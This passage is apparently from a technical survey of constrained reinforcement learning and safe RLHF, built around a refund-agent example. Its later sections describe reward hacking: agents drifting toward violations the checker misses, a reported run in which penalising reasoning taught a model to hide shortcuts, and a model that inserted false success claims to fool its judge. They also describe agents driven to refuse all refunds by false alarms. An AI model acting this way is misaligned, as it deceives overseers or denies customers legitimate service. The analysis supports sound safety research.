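In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) applied the method to language models. They built on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on scores learned from people's comparisons of its answers. Reviewers compared each pair of answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and labeled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The researchers used these judgements to train a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model that gives harmful answers positive scores and harmless ones negative scores.

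They first defined the limit for each answer, so that no answer to any prompt could have a cost above zero. Because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this, they replaced it with a limit on the average cost. Du and colleagues note that many later methods also limit the average, since a limit on every possible answer is hard to enforce when training a neural network.

Averaging is especially lenient when costs can be negative. For example, nine harmless answers with a cost of −1 each and one harmful answer with a cost of 8 have an average cost of −0.1, which meets a limit of zero. A model can thus offset a harmful answer by making other answers very harmless. If the cost is a count of violations, it can't be negative, so harmless answers can't subtract from the total.

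The average limit still worked well. After three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers from Alpaca-7B, a small early chat model, fell from 53.08% to 2.45% on the researchers' test prompts, and human reviewers also found the answers more helpful. These improvements can't all be attributed to the multiplier, because each round used new human judgements and the last two added prompts from deliberate attacks on the model.

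Dai and colleagues also compared the multiplier with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less, or 5 or more, sacrificed one aim for the other. Weights of 1 and 2 balanced the two better but still did worse than the adjusted multiplier. A weight between 2 and 5 might have done better, so the comparison mainly shows that setting the weight by hand is awkward.

Some later work reduces the training the method needs. Safe RLHF trains three models, while Du and colleagues train two by learning directly from the comparisons. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and balances reward against cost as the model generates text. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) extends the approach to continuing interactions of varying length and proves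 that training converges. Such interactions are closer to an agent's work than single answers are.

Other work strengthened the limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a guarantee that, with high probability, the trained model meets it. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) replaces the average with a requirement that, at every level of harm, the trained model be no more likely than a reference model to exceed that level. Many mild answers then can't make up for a few terrible ones, but the trained model may still be as harmful as the reference.

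*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) requires every version of the model that runs during training to meet the limits, including versions that run only to collect feedback. This matters for an agent that learns on live accounts, because an ordinary multiplier rises only after violations have happened.

### One budget for serious and minor violations

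A developer with many rules might add up all the costs and set one limit on the total. Suppose a serious violation has a cost of 5 and gains the agent 4 points of reward, a minor one has a cost of 1 and gains it 0.5 points, and the limit is an average cost of 0.5 per trajectory.

| | Serious violation | Minor violation |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 5 | 1 |
| Reward gained | 4 | 0.5 |
| Reward per unit of cost | 0.8 | 0.5 |
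| Violations per trajectory if the whole budget goes on them | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Total reward gained per trajectory | 0.4 | 0.25 |

The agent earns the most reward by using its whole cost allowance on serious violations, committing one in every ten trajectories. The multiplier settles at 0.8, where the penalty for a serious violation cancels the reward gained from it. At that multiplier, a minor violation loses the agent 0.3 points overall, so the agent keeps every minor rule, including those on paperwork. The average cost is 0.5, as the developer required.

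In general, the agent spends a shared budget on whichever violation gains the most reward per unit of cost. Making a serious violation cost five times as much as a minor one doesn't help here, because the serious one gains eight times as much reward. The agent would switch to minor violations only if a serious one cost more than eight times as much as a minor one. To set the costs correctly, the developer would have to know how much reward each violation gains, and that varies from task to task.

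Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) define their problem with such a pooled budget in *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They work with simulated robots and cars, and turn each safety rule into a cost with its own weight and limit. The total budget is the weighted sum of the limits. Suppose a refund company would accept 0.02 serious violations and 0.4 minor ones per trajectory. With weights of 5 and 1, the budget is 5 × 0.02 + 1 × 0.4 = 0.5. An agent that uses the whole budget on serious violations commits 0.1 per trajectory, five times what the company would accept.

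Zhang and colleagues' training procedure avoids this by giving each rule its own multiplier and limit, as the constrained version of GRPO described earlier also does. With separate limits, the refund agent would gain 0.08 points from serious violations and 0.2 from minor ones, for a total of 0.28. Under the pooled budget it could gain 0.4, and the difference of 0.12 is what it would gain from the extra serious violations.

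Separate limits for "serious" and "minor" violations can still group too many rules together. If verification and customer privacy share one serious limit, the agent may follow every rule on one and use the whole allowance to break rules on the other. Because the limit counts violations regardless of the size of each payment, the agent does best to break rules only on the calls where it gains most from doing so.

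### Good trajectories pay for bad ones

A limit on average cost also lets low-cost trajectories offset high-cost ones. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of an agent with no cost in 90 trajectories and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its average cost is 10, well within a limit of 25, although one trajectory in ten has a cost four times the limit.

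The bad trajectories can depend systematically on where the agent starts. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) trained agents to balance a double pendulum in a simulation where good performance tended to raise the safety cost. Agents trained with two standard methods that limit the average cost learned to put performance first from some starting positions and safety first from others. Both methods met the limit on average, but individual attempts varied widely, and some resembled those of an agent with no safety limit.

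A refund agent could likewise verify everyone who calls about a damaged parcel but pay everyone who mentions a hospital without verification. If only 2% of callers mention a hospital, the agent meets its limit of 0.02. An impostor who discovers this pattern will succeed every time, and the average will rise as others copy it. An average limit applies to the mix of calls in training, so it offers little protection if callers change their behavior.

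The number of violations in a trajectory matters only where an agent can commit several. If each call allows at most one unverified payment, an average of 0.02 per call means that 2% of calls contain one. If a call can contain ten, the same average may come from 0.2% of calls, each containing ten.

### Four training methods in one game

Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, compared average and per-episode limits directly. They used Craftax, a survival game in which an agent gathers resources, makes tools and fights off monsters. They added three rules, each meant to forbid something that earns points:

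- No Killing: the agent must not kill harmless creatures, which are easy food. It can grow plants instead.
- Sustainability: every unit of wood beyond the eighth in an episode is a violation.
- Proportional Force: the agent must not kill a hostile creature from more than five tiles away.

They trained agents in four ways. The first subtracted 10 points per violation, and in some versions also ended the episode after the first or fourth violation. The second used a weighted sum, with five weights on violations. The third used a Lagrange multiplier to limit the average number of violations per episode to 0.5, 1, 2 or 4. The fourth gave each episode its own limit on violations. With variants and controls, this came to 183 training runs of a billion game steps each.

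One detector then scored every agent under the same conditions, with no penalties and no early endings. It counted every violation, whereas the game itself records only the first kill of each type of creature in an episode. The evaluation used about 2,400 episodes for each setting.

An agent trained without the No Killing rule scored 37.1 points and killed a harmless creature in 95% of episodes. Reducing violations to near zero lowered the score by about 5 to 6 points under every method. When the researchers plotted average score against average violations, all four methods lay on the same curve. They expected this, because each point on the best possible curve of averages can be reached by some weighted sum. A per-episode budget can't improve on that curve. It can only change how the violations are spread across episodes.

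The spread did differ. These are the No Killing results for three agents with similar scores:

| Training | Average score | Episodes with more than one violation | Average violations in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget of one per episode | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Lagrange multiplier, average limit 0.5 | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Weighted sum, lowest weight | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

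The agent with a per-episode budget never killed three creatures in one episode. The gap between it and the Lagrangian agent is small, but larger than the variation between training runs would explain.

The weighted sum's disadvantage is smaller than the table suggests. Singh and colleagues say the comparison favors the weighted sum because its score is higher, but on this curve a higher score comes with more killing. The agent killed in 76% of episodes, so its worst episodes would be worse even if violations were spread in the same way. A stricter weighted sum scored 32.9, and its worst tenth averaged 1.18 violations. Linear interpolation between the two agents gives about 1.7 violations at a score of 34.2, which is still clearly worse than 1.04 or 1.14.

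### How the per-episode budget works

The fourth method scores each episode with the formula

utility = G × game score − ρ × v

where v is the number of violations and ρ is a charge for each one. G is a gate that stays close to 1 while the episode is within its budget and drops almost to 0 once it isn't:

G = 1 / (1 + e^(−12 × (k + 0.5 − v)))

Here k is the budget. The formula is a smooth version of the thresholded lexicographic order described earlier, because the game score counts only if the episode stays within the budget. With k = 1, ρ = 1 and a game score of 34, the utility is 34.0 for an episode with no violations, 32.9 with one and −1.9 with two. A third violation lowers the utility by about another point, so the formula still penalizes violations beyond the budget.

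During play, the agent's reward at each step is the change in utility since the previous step. Suppose it has scored 20 points with one violation, for a utility of 18.95. If it kills a second creature, its utility falls to −1.95, so the reward for that step is −20.9. The agent can see its running totals because the best action depends on whether it has already used its budget.

That extra information might have explained the result by itself. To check, the researchers gave the same running totals to agents trained on a weighted sum. One of these agents scored 32.5, and its worst tenth averaged 1.12 violations, much like the ordinary weighted sum at a similar score, so the information alone didn't produce the tighter limit. The agent with the per-episode budget had a somewhat different score from this one, but it did better on both score and violations.

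Raising the budget from one violation to two and then four did not improve the average score, which went from 34.2 to 34.0 and 33.2, but violations in the worst tenth rose from 1.04 to 1.50 and 2.10. Most of the gain evidently came from the first kill.

The remaining problem is that the agent uses what the budget permits. A kill was worth about 2.5 points and cost only 1 within the budget, so the agent killed in roughly half of all episodes (48% in one of the paper's tables, 56% in another). An agent that paid an unverified caller in half of its calls would be useless to a refund company.

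A company would set the budget for serious violations to zero, and at that setting the method had little advantage over a plain penalty. The agent with a budget of zero scored 30.9 with almost no violations. An agent trained with a plain penalty of 10, which didn't end the episode, scored 31.8 and committed violations in 1% of episodes. The penalty was four times the reward for a kill, so the ordinary weighted sum already ranked conduct correctly. The per-episode budget is more useful for rules that an agent may break occasionally but not repeatedly, such as a rule against putting callers on hold.

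### The other two rules

Under the Sustainability rule, the methods differed more. At a score of about 34.5, the worst tenth of episodes averaged 1.14 violations under the per-episode budget and 3.73 with the Lagrange multiplier. More than one violation occurred in 10% of episodes under the budget and 55% with the multiplier.

These figures should be read with caution, because an agent with two or more violations in a tenth of its episodes would average at least 2 in its worst tenth, not 1.14. They may combine three training runs that behaved very differently, since one run under this rule collapsed. The agents also had little reason to use their budget, because an extra unit of wood was worth only about 1.1 points and the penalty was 1. One strong weighted sum did better than the other methods on both average score and average violations.

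The Proportional Force rule didn't test the methods, because even the unconstrained agent almost never attacked from a distance. But it revealed a weakness in a variant that learned its utility from pairs of ranked episodes instead of using the formula. None of the example episodes for this rule had more than one violation. For a game score of 40, the learned utility was −21.9 with three violations and −26.2 with one, so the worse episode ranked higher. A developer who wants a score to rank repeated violations correctly should state that order or include repeated violations in the examples.

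All the results come from one game, with three training runs per setting. Training also discounted later rewards slightly, so the changes in utility didn't add up exactly to the episode's total. The researchers estimate that this shifted scores by up to 3 or 4 points. They limit their conclusion to harms that good conduct elsewhere can't undo, and recommend average limits where only the long-run total matters, as with electricity use. An average limit would therefore suit missing reason codes better than payments to impostors, which are closer to the dead creatures because good conduct elsewhere can't undo them.

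### Tracking the remaining budget

Sauté RL, which Singh and colleagues didn't test, also keeps each trajectory within its own budget. It adds the remaining budget to the agent's observations. This budget starts at d and falls with every cost. The agent receives its normal reward while any budget is left. Once the total cost exceeds d, a large penalty replaces that reward at every step.

Sootla and colleagues prove that if the penalty for exceeding the budget were infinite and some behavior could avoid it, the best agent would stay within budget with probability one. In practice, the penalty has to be finite. On the double pendulum, raising it from 0 to 100 reduced the number of attempts that went over budget, but raising it to 10,000 or more increased that number again, probably because such large penalties disrupted training.

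On a simpler pendulum task, three training algorithms kept every test attempt within budget when combined with Sauté RL. The same algorithms let some attempts exceed the budget when combined with Lagrange multipliers instead. In a harder navigation task, a few attempts exceeded the budget even with Sauté RL.

The agent needs to see how much of its budget remains. When it couldn't see this, the double-pendulum agent stayed far below the limit and performed much worse. Similarly, a refund agent that is allowed to put a caller on hold twice has to be cautious every time if it can't tell how many times it has already done so.

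After an overspend, Sauté RL gives the same penalty for alerting the fraud team as for paying another impostor. A veto has the same weakness, but the Craftax formula avoids it. Every further step adds to the penalty, so the agent does best by ending the call as soon as possible. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) replaces the infinite penalty with a bounded one based on how much each step changes the running total. But it is designed for long-run averages, so it doesn't protect each trajectory as Sauté RL does.

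Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, apply the idea to a language model without retraining it. Their program tracks a safety budget while the model writes and steers it towards continuations that stay within the budget. It produced safe answers 91.04% of the time with Alpaca-7B and 100% with the final model from *Safe RLHF*. In theory, the answers are safe with a probability approaching one, but the program can only choose among the continuations it searches, and a less safe model generates fewer good ones.

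Sauté RL has so far handled only one limit at a time, and agents can still exceed that limit during training. An operating policy with several serious rules would need a separate running budget for each.

### Limits on the worst trajectories

Another approach averages cost over only the worst trajectories. The usual measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), which at the 10% level is the average cost of the worst tenth. In Tetteh and Fleming's example, the overall average is 10 and the CVaR is 100, so a CVaR limit of 25 would rule the agent out. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version that maximizes the average reward of the worst fraction of answers.

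When violations are rare and happen at most once per trajectory, limiting the average over the worst tenth of trajectories is the same as setting a stricter limit on the average over all of them. If 1% of calls contain one unverified payment, the average is 0.01 over all calls and 0.1 over the worst tenth. A limit of 0.02 on the worst tenth is therefore the same as a limit of 0.002 on all calls. The worst-tenth limit adds something new only when a trajectory can contain several violations or when violations differ in severity.

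Tail limits are also hard to meet in some tasks. Tetteh and Fleming first tested five standard methods with average limits on simulated robots that had to reach a goal among hazards. The worst tenth of attempts had costs 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit. Most of these agents also broke the average limit, so averaging wasn't the only cause of these high costs. One agent met the average limit, with an average cost of 19 against a limit of 25, but the cost for its worst tenth of attempts was 139.

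They then tried stricter methods, including a version of Sauté RL and two kinds of CVaR limit, in 38 training runs. As the penalties grew, the robots almost stopped making progress, yet the worst tenth of attempts still had costs more than about five times the limit. Simulated running robots with a speed limit were much easier to control. Several methods, including an ordinary Lagrange multiplier with a lower average limit, kept these robots' worst attempts within the limit without slowing them much.

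The likely explanation is how often an agent could be both safe and successful. The running robots often managed both. In one navigation task, safe attempts achieved almost nothing, and in another only 7% of attempts were safe. Tetteh and Fleming note that every easy task involved running and every hard one navigation, so some other difference between the two kinds of task could be responsible. Still, their explanation fits refund calls from people who have lost their security code. Transferring these callers to a colleague, as mentioned earlier, would help more than a stricter limit.

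### A fixed penalty for the excess

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, keep the average limit but drop the adjustable multiplier. They maximize

average reward − λ × max(0, average cost − d)

with a fixed λ. The penalty applies only to the part of the average cost that exceeds the limit, and researchers call such a penalty rectified.

This solves the problem of the refund agent's mixture. With d = 0.02 and λ = 5, each unverified payment within the limit adds 3.6 points, and each one beyond it adds 3.6 but subtracts 5. The best agent therefore pays exactly a fifth of the callers who have no code. A fixed penalty on every violation could not achieve this. The agent also has an incentive to use its full allowance.

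Pandit and colleagues prove that a large enough λ keeps the excess below any chosen amount ε. The best agent under this formula scores at least as well as the best agent within the limit, so its penalty can't exceed the extra reward it earns over that agent. If rewards run from 0 to R, a λ of R/ε is enough. Their theorem also allows rewards down to −R. The extra reward can then reach 2R, so λ has to be twice as large.

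The required weight λ can be very large. For refund scores from 0 to 14 and a permitted excess of 0.001 payments per call, it must be 14,000. In their experiments, the researchers used a moderate λ that they didn't derive from the theorem. Human reviewers preferred the resulting model's answers in about 60% of comparisons, but the researchers had also used a new cost model, so the penalty may not explain the preference.

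Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that their limit applies to the average and not to each answer. They argue that enforcing it on every answer would make training depend on the single worst one. A developer can avoid both extremes by measuring the excess within each trajectory and then averaging it:

average of max(0, violations in the trajectory − k)

Suppose 990 of 1,000 calls contain no unverified payments and each of the other ten contains ten. The average is 0.1 per call, which is below a limit of 1, so the formula that Pandit and colleagues use gives an excess of zero. The per-trajectory version with k = 1 gives an excess of nine payments for each of those ten calls, or 90 in total. With k = 0, the total is 100.

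## What happens when the checker misses violations?

The scores, vetoes and cost limits described so far act only on violations the checker reports. If the refund agent pays an unverified caller and the checker records the caller as verified, the agent gets its full reward, and training makes such payments more likely. Ranking the scores correctly doesn't help, because the checker has given this trajectory the wrong score.

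### The detection condition

Suppose a breach earns the agent g extra points, the checker catches a share q of such breaches, and each one it catches costs L points. On average, a breach then changes the reward by

g − q × L

so it pays whenever g is greater than q × L. With a penalty of 10 and a gain of 3, a breach pays once the checker catches fewer than 30% of them. With perfect detection, any penalty above 3 would be enough.

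In a weighted sum, L is the weight on verification, because an agent that skips verification without being caught still gets full credit for it. This makes the dominance condition stricter. The nine formalities are worth 9 points in total, so verification must be worth more than 9/q points, where q is the fraction of breaches the checker catches. That threshold is 9 with a perfect checker, 18 if it catches half of the breaches and 90 if it catches a tenth.

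An average detection rate can be misleading. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of breach, and the checker always catches nine of them and never catches the tenth. If a breach gains the agent 3 points and the penalty for being caught is 10, the average penalty is 9 points per breach, three times the gain. But the tenth kind still earns 3 points every time, however large the penalty. Training therefore discourages the first nine kinds and reinforces the tenth, so the detection rate falls towards zero even though the checker hasn't changed.

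### Why a larger penalty raises the return to going undetected

A breach that the checker catches scores L points less than the same breach when it goes unnoticed, so a larger penalty makes it more valuable to avoid detection. Suppose an open breach gains 3 points and the checker catches it 90% of the time. A less visible version takes effort worth 1 point, and the checker catches it 10% of the time. These are the average changes in reward:

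| Penalty | Keep the rule | Open breach | Less visible breach | Best for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +2.1 | +1.9 | Open breach |
| 10 | 0 | −6 | +1 | Less visible breach |
| 25 | 0 | −19.5 | −0.5 | Keep the rule |

When the penalty rises from 1 to 10, reported violations fall by a factor of nine, but the agent breaks the rule as often as before. A developer who sees only the reports would call this a success. A penalty above 20 deters both the more visible and the less visible kind of breach. A larger penalty can therefore work if the checker has some chance of catching each kind, but no penalty is large enough if it never catches the less visible kind.

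The agent doesn't have to plan this. If all eight attempts in a GRPO group skip verification and the checker catches seven, the attempt it misses gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38, regardless of the size of the penalty. Without division by the standard deviation, the missed attempt scores 8.75 points above the group mean with a penalty of 10 and 43.75 points above it with a penalty of 50.

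### A penalty on written reasoning

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a shift of this kind that Google saw in a small training run. The run penalized shortcuts, meaning solutions that score well without doing the task properly. The penalty also accidentally applied to the reasoning the model writes out on the way to an answer.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes measurements from Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). During training, terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% increase means 26% more shortcuts, the unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled and the mentioned ones fell by only about a tenth.

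In a comparable run where the checker could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This is decent evidence that the penalty caused the model's silence about shortcuts, but it comes from a single small run that was not part of any production model's training. The run also doesn't show what a larger or smaller penalty would have done.

When an agent handles refunds, its written reasoning is one of the few places where the company might learn that the agent skipped a check. If the compliance score penalizes what the agent writes there, the agent may stop mentioning skipped checks but still skip just as many.

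### Checker failure and rubric failure

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how a checker's errors grow during training. They distinguish two problems. In one, the checker gives credit for a criterion that the answer doesn't meet. In the other, the checker applies the criteria correctly, but the criteria leave out something important.

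Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, using a language model to check each answer against a weighted checklist for that question. Some runs used GPT-4o-mini, a cheap and fairly weak checker, and others used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models from different companies then judged the same answers against the same checklists, but their verdicts were not used in training.

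Before training, the researchers compared possible checkers with this panel's majority verdict. The table shows the results for the medical questions as shares of all verdicts.

| Checker | Agrees with panel | Credits an unmet criterion | Rejects a met criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 4.4% | 3.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 1.0% |

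All four checkers credited unmet criteria more often than they rejected met ones. In checking an operating policy, the first error corresponds to missing a violation and the second to a false alarm.

During training, the researchers compared each version of the model with the version 25 steps earlier and looked only at criteria for which the checker had just started to give credit:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three judges reject / weight of all new credits

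With GPT-4o-mini as the checker, the share of newly earned credits that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. A credit counts as wrong only when all three judges reject it, so the true rates may be higher. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same rise in medicine when GPT-4o-mini was the checker.

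Results on HealthBench, an external benchmark, support the panel's view. The medical model trained with the weak checker peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the one trained with the strong checker kept improving to the end of training.

The researchers sorted 53,447 cases in which a checker wrongly gave credit by cause. In 36.0% of cases, the criterion asked for several things and the answer supplied only some of them. In 34.6%, the checker credited the answer with something it had not stated, and in 29.4% it accepted a related point in place of the required one. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three causes occurred in nearly the same proportions for both models. A second model judge may therefore add less protection than its own error rate suggests. Two checkers that each miss 30% of violations would together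 miss 9% if their errors were independent, but 30% if they missed the same ones.

The obvious remedy for the first cause in an operating policy is to split compound rules into separate checks. For example, "ask two security questions and match the address" can become three checks, so the checker never has to decide whether meeting part of a rule is good enough. The three should still be scored together as one serious rule, because otherwise the agent gets partial credit for an incomplete verification.

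Mahmoud and colleagues looked for missing criteria by asking the panel to compare answers from before and after training with the strong checker. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they had the medical checklists, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers were 1.07 points more complete, but 0.85 points less factually correct and 2.91 points less concise.

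A stronger checker reduced this damage but did not prevent it. Overall quality in medicine fell by 0.95 points after training with the strong checker, compared with 2.26 with the weak one. The remaining loss resembles the medical result in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, and the remedy is to add the missing rules.

These results come from written answers, and the checkers mostly erred by giving credit for missing content, not by approving harmful actions. Each setting also had only one training run, and the models on the panel may miss some of the same errors as the checkers. The results still give developers a strong reason not to rely on a detection rate measured before training.

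### What a false alarm costs

A checker can also report a violation that never happened. If it wrongly flags a share f of clean trajectories, keeping the rule costs f × L on average, and a breach pays when

g > (q − f) × L

A checker that catches half of all violations but also flags a quarter of compliant calls deters violations no better than one that catches a quarter of them and flags no compliant calls.

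The table compares missed violations with false alarms for the refund agent. The middle column gives the detection rate needed to score S below P, assuming no false alarms. S skips verification but follows all nine formalities, while P verifies but follows only three. The last column shows what a flawless attempt loses if the checker wrongly reports skipped verification.

| Reward | Detection needed | Loss from a false alarm |
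|---|---|---|
| Sum, verification worth 5 | Not possible | 5 of 14 points (36%) |
| Sum, verification worth 10 | 60% | 10 of 19 points (53%) |
| Sum, verification worth 50 | 12% | 50 of 59 points (85%) |
| Veto on the original weights | 43% | 14 of 14 points (100%) |

In a weighted sum, false alarms do little harm only when verification has a small weight, but that weight is then too small to deter even breaches that the checker always catches. Any change that makes a miss less harmful makes a false alarm more harmful, because both harms depend on how many points depend on the verdict.

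Giving compliance strict priority works like an infinite penalty, so it deters every breach that the checker has some chance of catching. But it also makes the agent avoid any legitimate action that is more likely than the alternatives to cause a false alarm. If the checker sometimes flags proper refunds but never flags refusals, the agent scores best by refusing every refund request.

A limit on violations applies only to those the checker reports, so a limit of 0.02 per call permits 0.05 actual violations per call if the checker catches 40% of them. As the agent moves towards violations that the checker misses, the reported violation rate falls and so does the multiplier. False alarms cause the opposite problem. If the checker flags 3% of clean refunds, an agent that pays every refund properly still exceeds the limit, and the multiplier keeps rising until the agent turns away at least a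 third of its customers.

The risk of a wrongful veto also grows with the number of serious rules. If the checker has a 3% chance of wrongly reporting a violation of each rule the agent keeps, and its errors are independent, then with ten such rules it will veto 26% of flawless trajectories.

GRPO weakens the contrast between losing part of the reward and losing all of it. If the checker wrongly flags one of eight flawless attempts, that attempt gets −2.65 under every scheme in the table. The schemes differ only in more varied groups. In a group with five flawless attempts, one of them wrongly flagged, and three attempts like P, the flagged attempt gets −0.73 under the original sum and −2.13 under the veto.

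Random false alarms mostly add noise, since over many groups the checker flags the same conduct about as often as it passes it. False alarms with a pattern teach the agent a behavior, such as refusing every customer who has changed banks. Liu reports a fault of this kind in the tool-use score. After someone renamed a field in a company database, every accuracy score was zero for two days. Since the tool-use score multiplies its factors, a training run in those two days would have rewarded only format and efficiency, not correct tool use.

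### Programs and model judges

The two kinds of checker can decide different things:

| Rule | Program that reads the tool calls | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the caller before paying | Yes | Yes, less reliably |
| Refund no more than the order total | Yes, if a tool returned the total | Yes, less reliably |
| Explain a refusal decently | No | Yes, but people may disagree |
| Never guess at a customer's motives | Only set phrases | Yes, but people may disagree |
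| Pay only the real account holder | No | No |
| Call the customer back tomorrow | No | No |

When a program checks compliance, the agent's description of its own conduct can't affect the verdict. A model judge reads what the agent wrote, and early in training, He and colleagues found that their model had begun adding claims to its answers that it had succeeded, which misled the judge into giving high scores. They trained the judge further, which raised its score for agreement with people from 0.656 to 0.728. They also added two criteria for detecting such tricks, and report that this solved the problem in their experiments.

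The checker in *Policy-Verified Self-Training* records where each piece of text came from, and never counts text returned by a tool as a request from the customer. Programs can also check some claims in the agent's messages. One rule that Elkoussy and Perez tested requires every identifier, file path and number in the answer to have appeared in a tool result. It would catch an invented order number, but not a wrong conclusion drawn from a real one.

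A program checks exactly what its author wrote, so it can miss violations the author meant to catch. The checker in *Policy-Verified Self-Training* can accept a payment that an attacker requested if the payee already appears in the account's history, and the paper's results don't count such payments as violations. The checker misses them every time, so a larger penalty can't deter them. A judge that misses half of all breaches at random is less accurate, but with a penalty of 10, the average penalty per breach is 5, so it still deters every breach that gains less than 5 points. The recurring errors in the medical and science runs suggest that real judges seldom miss breaches at random. A gap in a program is at least easy to reproduce and repair once found.

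Neither approach works well for some rules. ToolRLA checks each reply with a set of fixed patterns and a small trained classifier, which passed the remark, described in an earlier section, about the client losing confidence. The same reply recommended monitoring the client's emotional state, which Liu regards as improper influence by the adviser. It broke none of the explicit rules because it promised no return and recommended no stock. Compliance officers supplied the judgement that the checker lacked, but they agreed with each other only 84% of the time before arbitration, which makes a rule that depends on their judgement a poor candidate for a veto.

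### Facts outside the trajectory

The last two rules in the table depend on facts that the trajectory doesn't contain. If an impostor has stolen the security code, the agent asks for the code, receives the correct one and pays the impostor. The trajectory looks the same as an ordinary verified refund, so even a checker that read it perfectly would approve it.

The rule "verify before paying" is a substitute for "don't pay impostors", chosen because a program can check it. It is reasonable for training because it covers only what the agent controls, but the company needs other evidence of how well it works. Customers may dispute payments weeks later, investigators may trace a fraud, and staff can phone a sample of account holders. This evidence arrives too late to score most training attempts, but it can show that the required questions no longer stop impostors.

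The same limit applies to simulated customers, who can be impostors only if the developer wrote them that way. Here the developer knows which customers are impostors and can score the outcome directly. But the agent may learn to recognize the simulator's impostors, who won't necessarily resemble real ones.

### Checks that training never uses

A check not used in training can reveal what the training checker misses, as the physicians' criteria did in the medical study. It works best if it uses different evidence, because a second program that applies the same rule to the same tool calls would repeat the first one's mistakes.

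*Policy-Verified Self-Training* used the same checker to select training pairs and to measure the fall in violations, so that result can't show which violations the checker missed. The benchmark also records whether each attack succeeded. The main method never used these records in training, so the near disappearance of successful attacks is better evidence than the fall in violations that the agent's conduct improved.

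The paper also reports the reverse experiment, in which bad examples were selected by whether the attack had succeeded. Successful attacks fell to 0.4%, but 22.0% of trajectories still contained a violation, about twice the share under the main method. An agent can therefore score almost perfectly on one check and poorly on another that covers more of the operating policy.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures reward hacking as the gap between the training reward and a separate quality signal. It finds that hacking sets in late, so a developer should track the gap throughout training. The paper also tests a way to prevent hacking, which is to leave out a random part of the checklist at each step, using the same part for every attempt at a question. This reduces the reward from fixed templates, but it would be risky for a serious rule. If a developer drops the checklist item for verification on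 30% of questions, the agent gains from skipping verification on those questions, as though the checker's detection rate were 30% lower. A developer could keep the serious rules in every checklist and drop only formalities.

Another way to test a detection method is to plant a known fault. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a chosen bias to the training judge and studies how the model learns to exploit it. Because the researchers know the bias, they can tell whether a monitoring tool has found the right problem. A refund company could do the same in a simulator to see whether its audits catch the fault.

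Human audits need a sample large enough to catch rare violations. If 1% of the calls that the checker approved contain a violation, an auditor who reads 100 of them has a 63% chance of finding at least one, and one who reads 300 has a 95% chance. It makes sense to concentrate on the kinds of calls that have recently started earning the agent more credit, because Mahmoud and colleagues found many wrong verdicts among such calls.

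They also offer a warning sign that needs no outside judge. The model writes answers with the checklist in its prompt, and the program measures how much less likely the same model would be to write them without it. This difference shrinks as the model learns what the checklist requires. It followed the panel's scores closely in all four main runs, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. With the weak checker, it stopped improving at about the same time as the panel's scores, while the training reward kept rising. Developers can use the measure to decide when to stop training, but not to identify which rule the agent has begun to break.

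A developer who keeps choosing the version that does best on a held-out check gradually turns that check into a training target. The developer should therefore reserve at least one check for the final decision.

### Blocking the call

For an action such as a payment, the company can run the checker before the tool call and refuse the call if it breaks a rule. This prevents every breach that the checker catches, including those that would still raise the agent's total reward after a penalty.

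A block alone gives the agent no reason to stop trying. A blocked attempt earns nothing and a missed one earns g, so an attempt gains (1 − q) × g on average, which is never negative. If the developer also subtracts L for each blocked attempt, trying pays only when

(1 − q) × g > q × L

Suppose a prohibited payment adds 3 to the agent's reward and getting caught subtracts 10. If the checker blocks the payments it catches, attempting one raises the agent's expected reward when the checker catches fewer than 23% of attempts. If the payment goes through and the penalty comes afterwards, the threshold is 30%. The main benefit of blocking is that the money stays in the account whenever the checker catches an attempt, which the reward doesn't measure.

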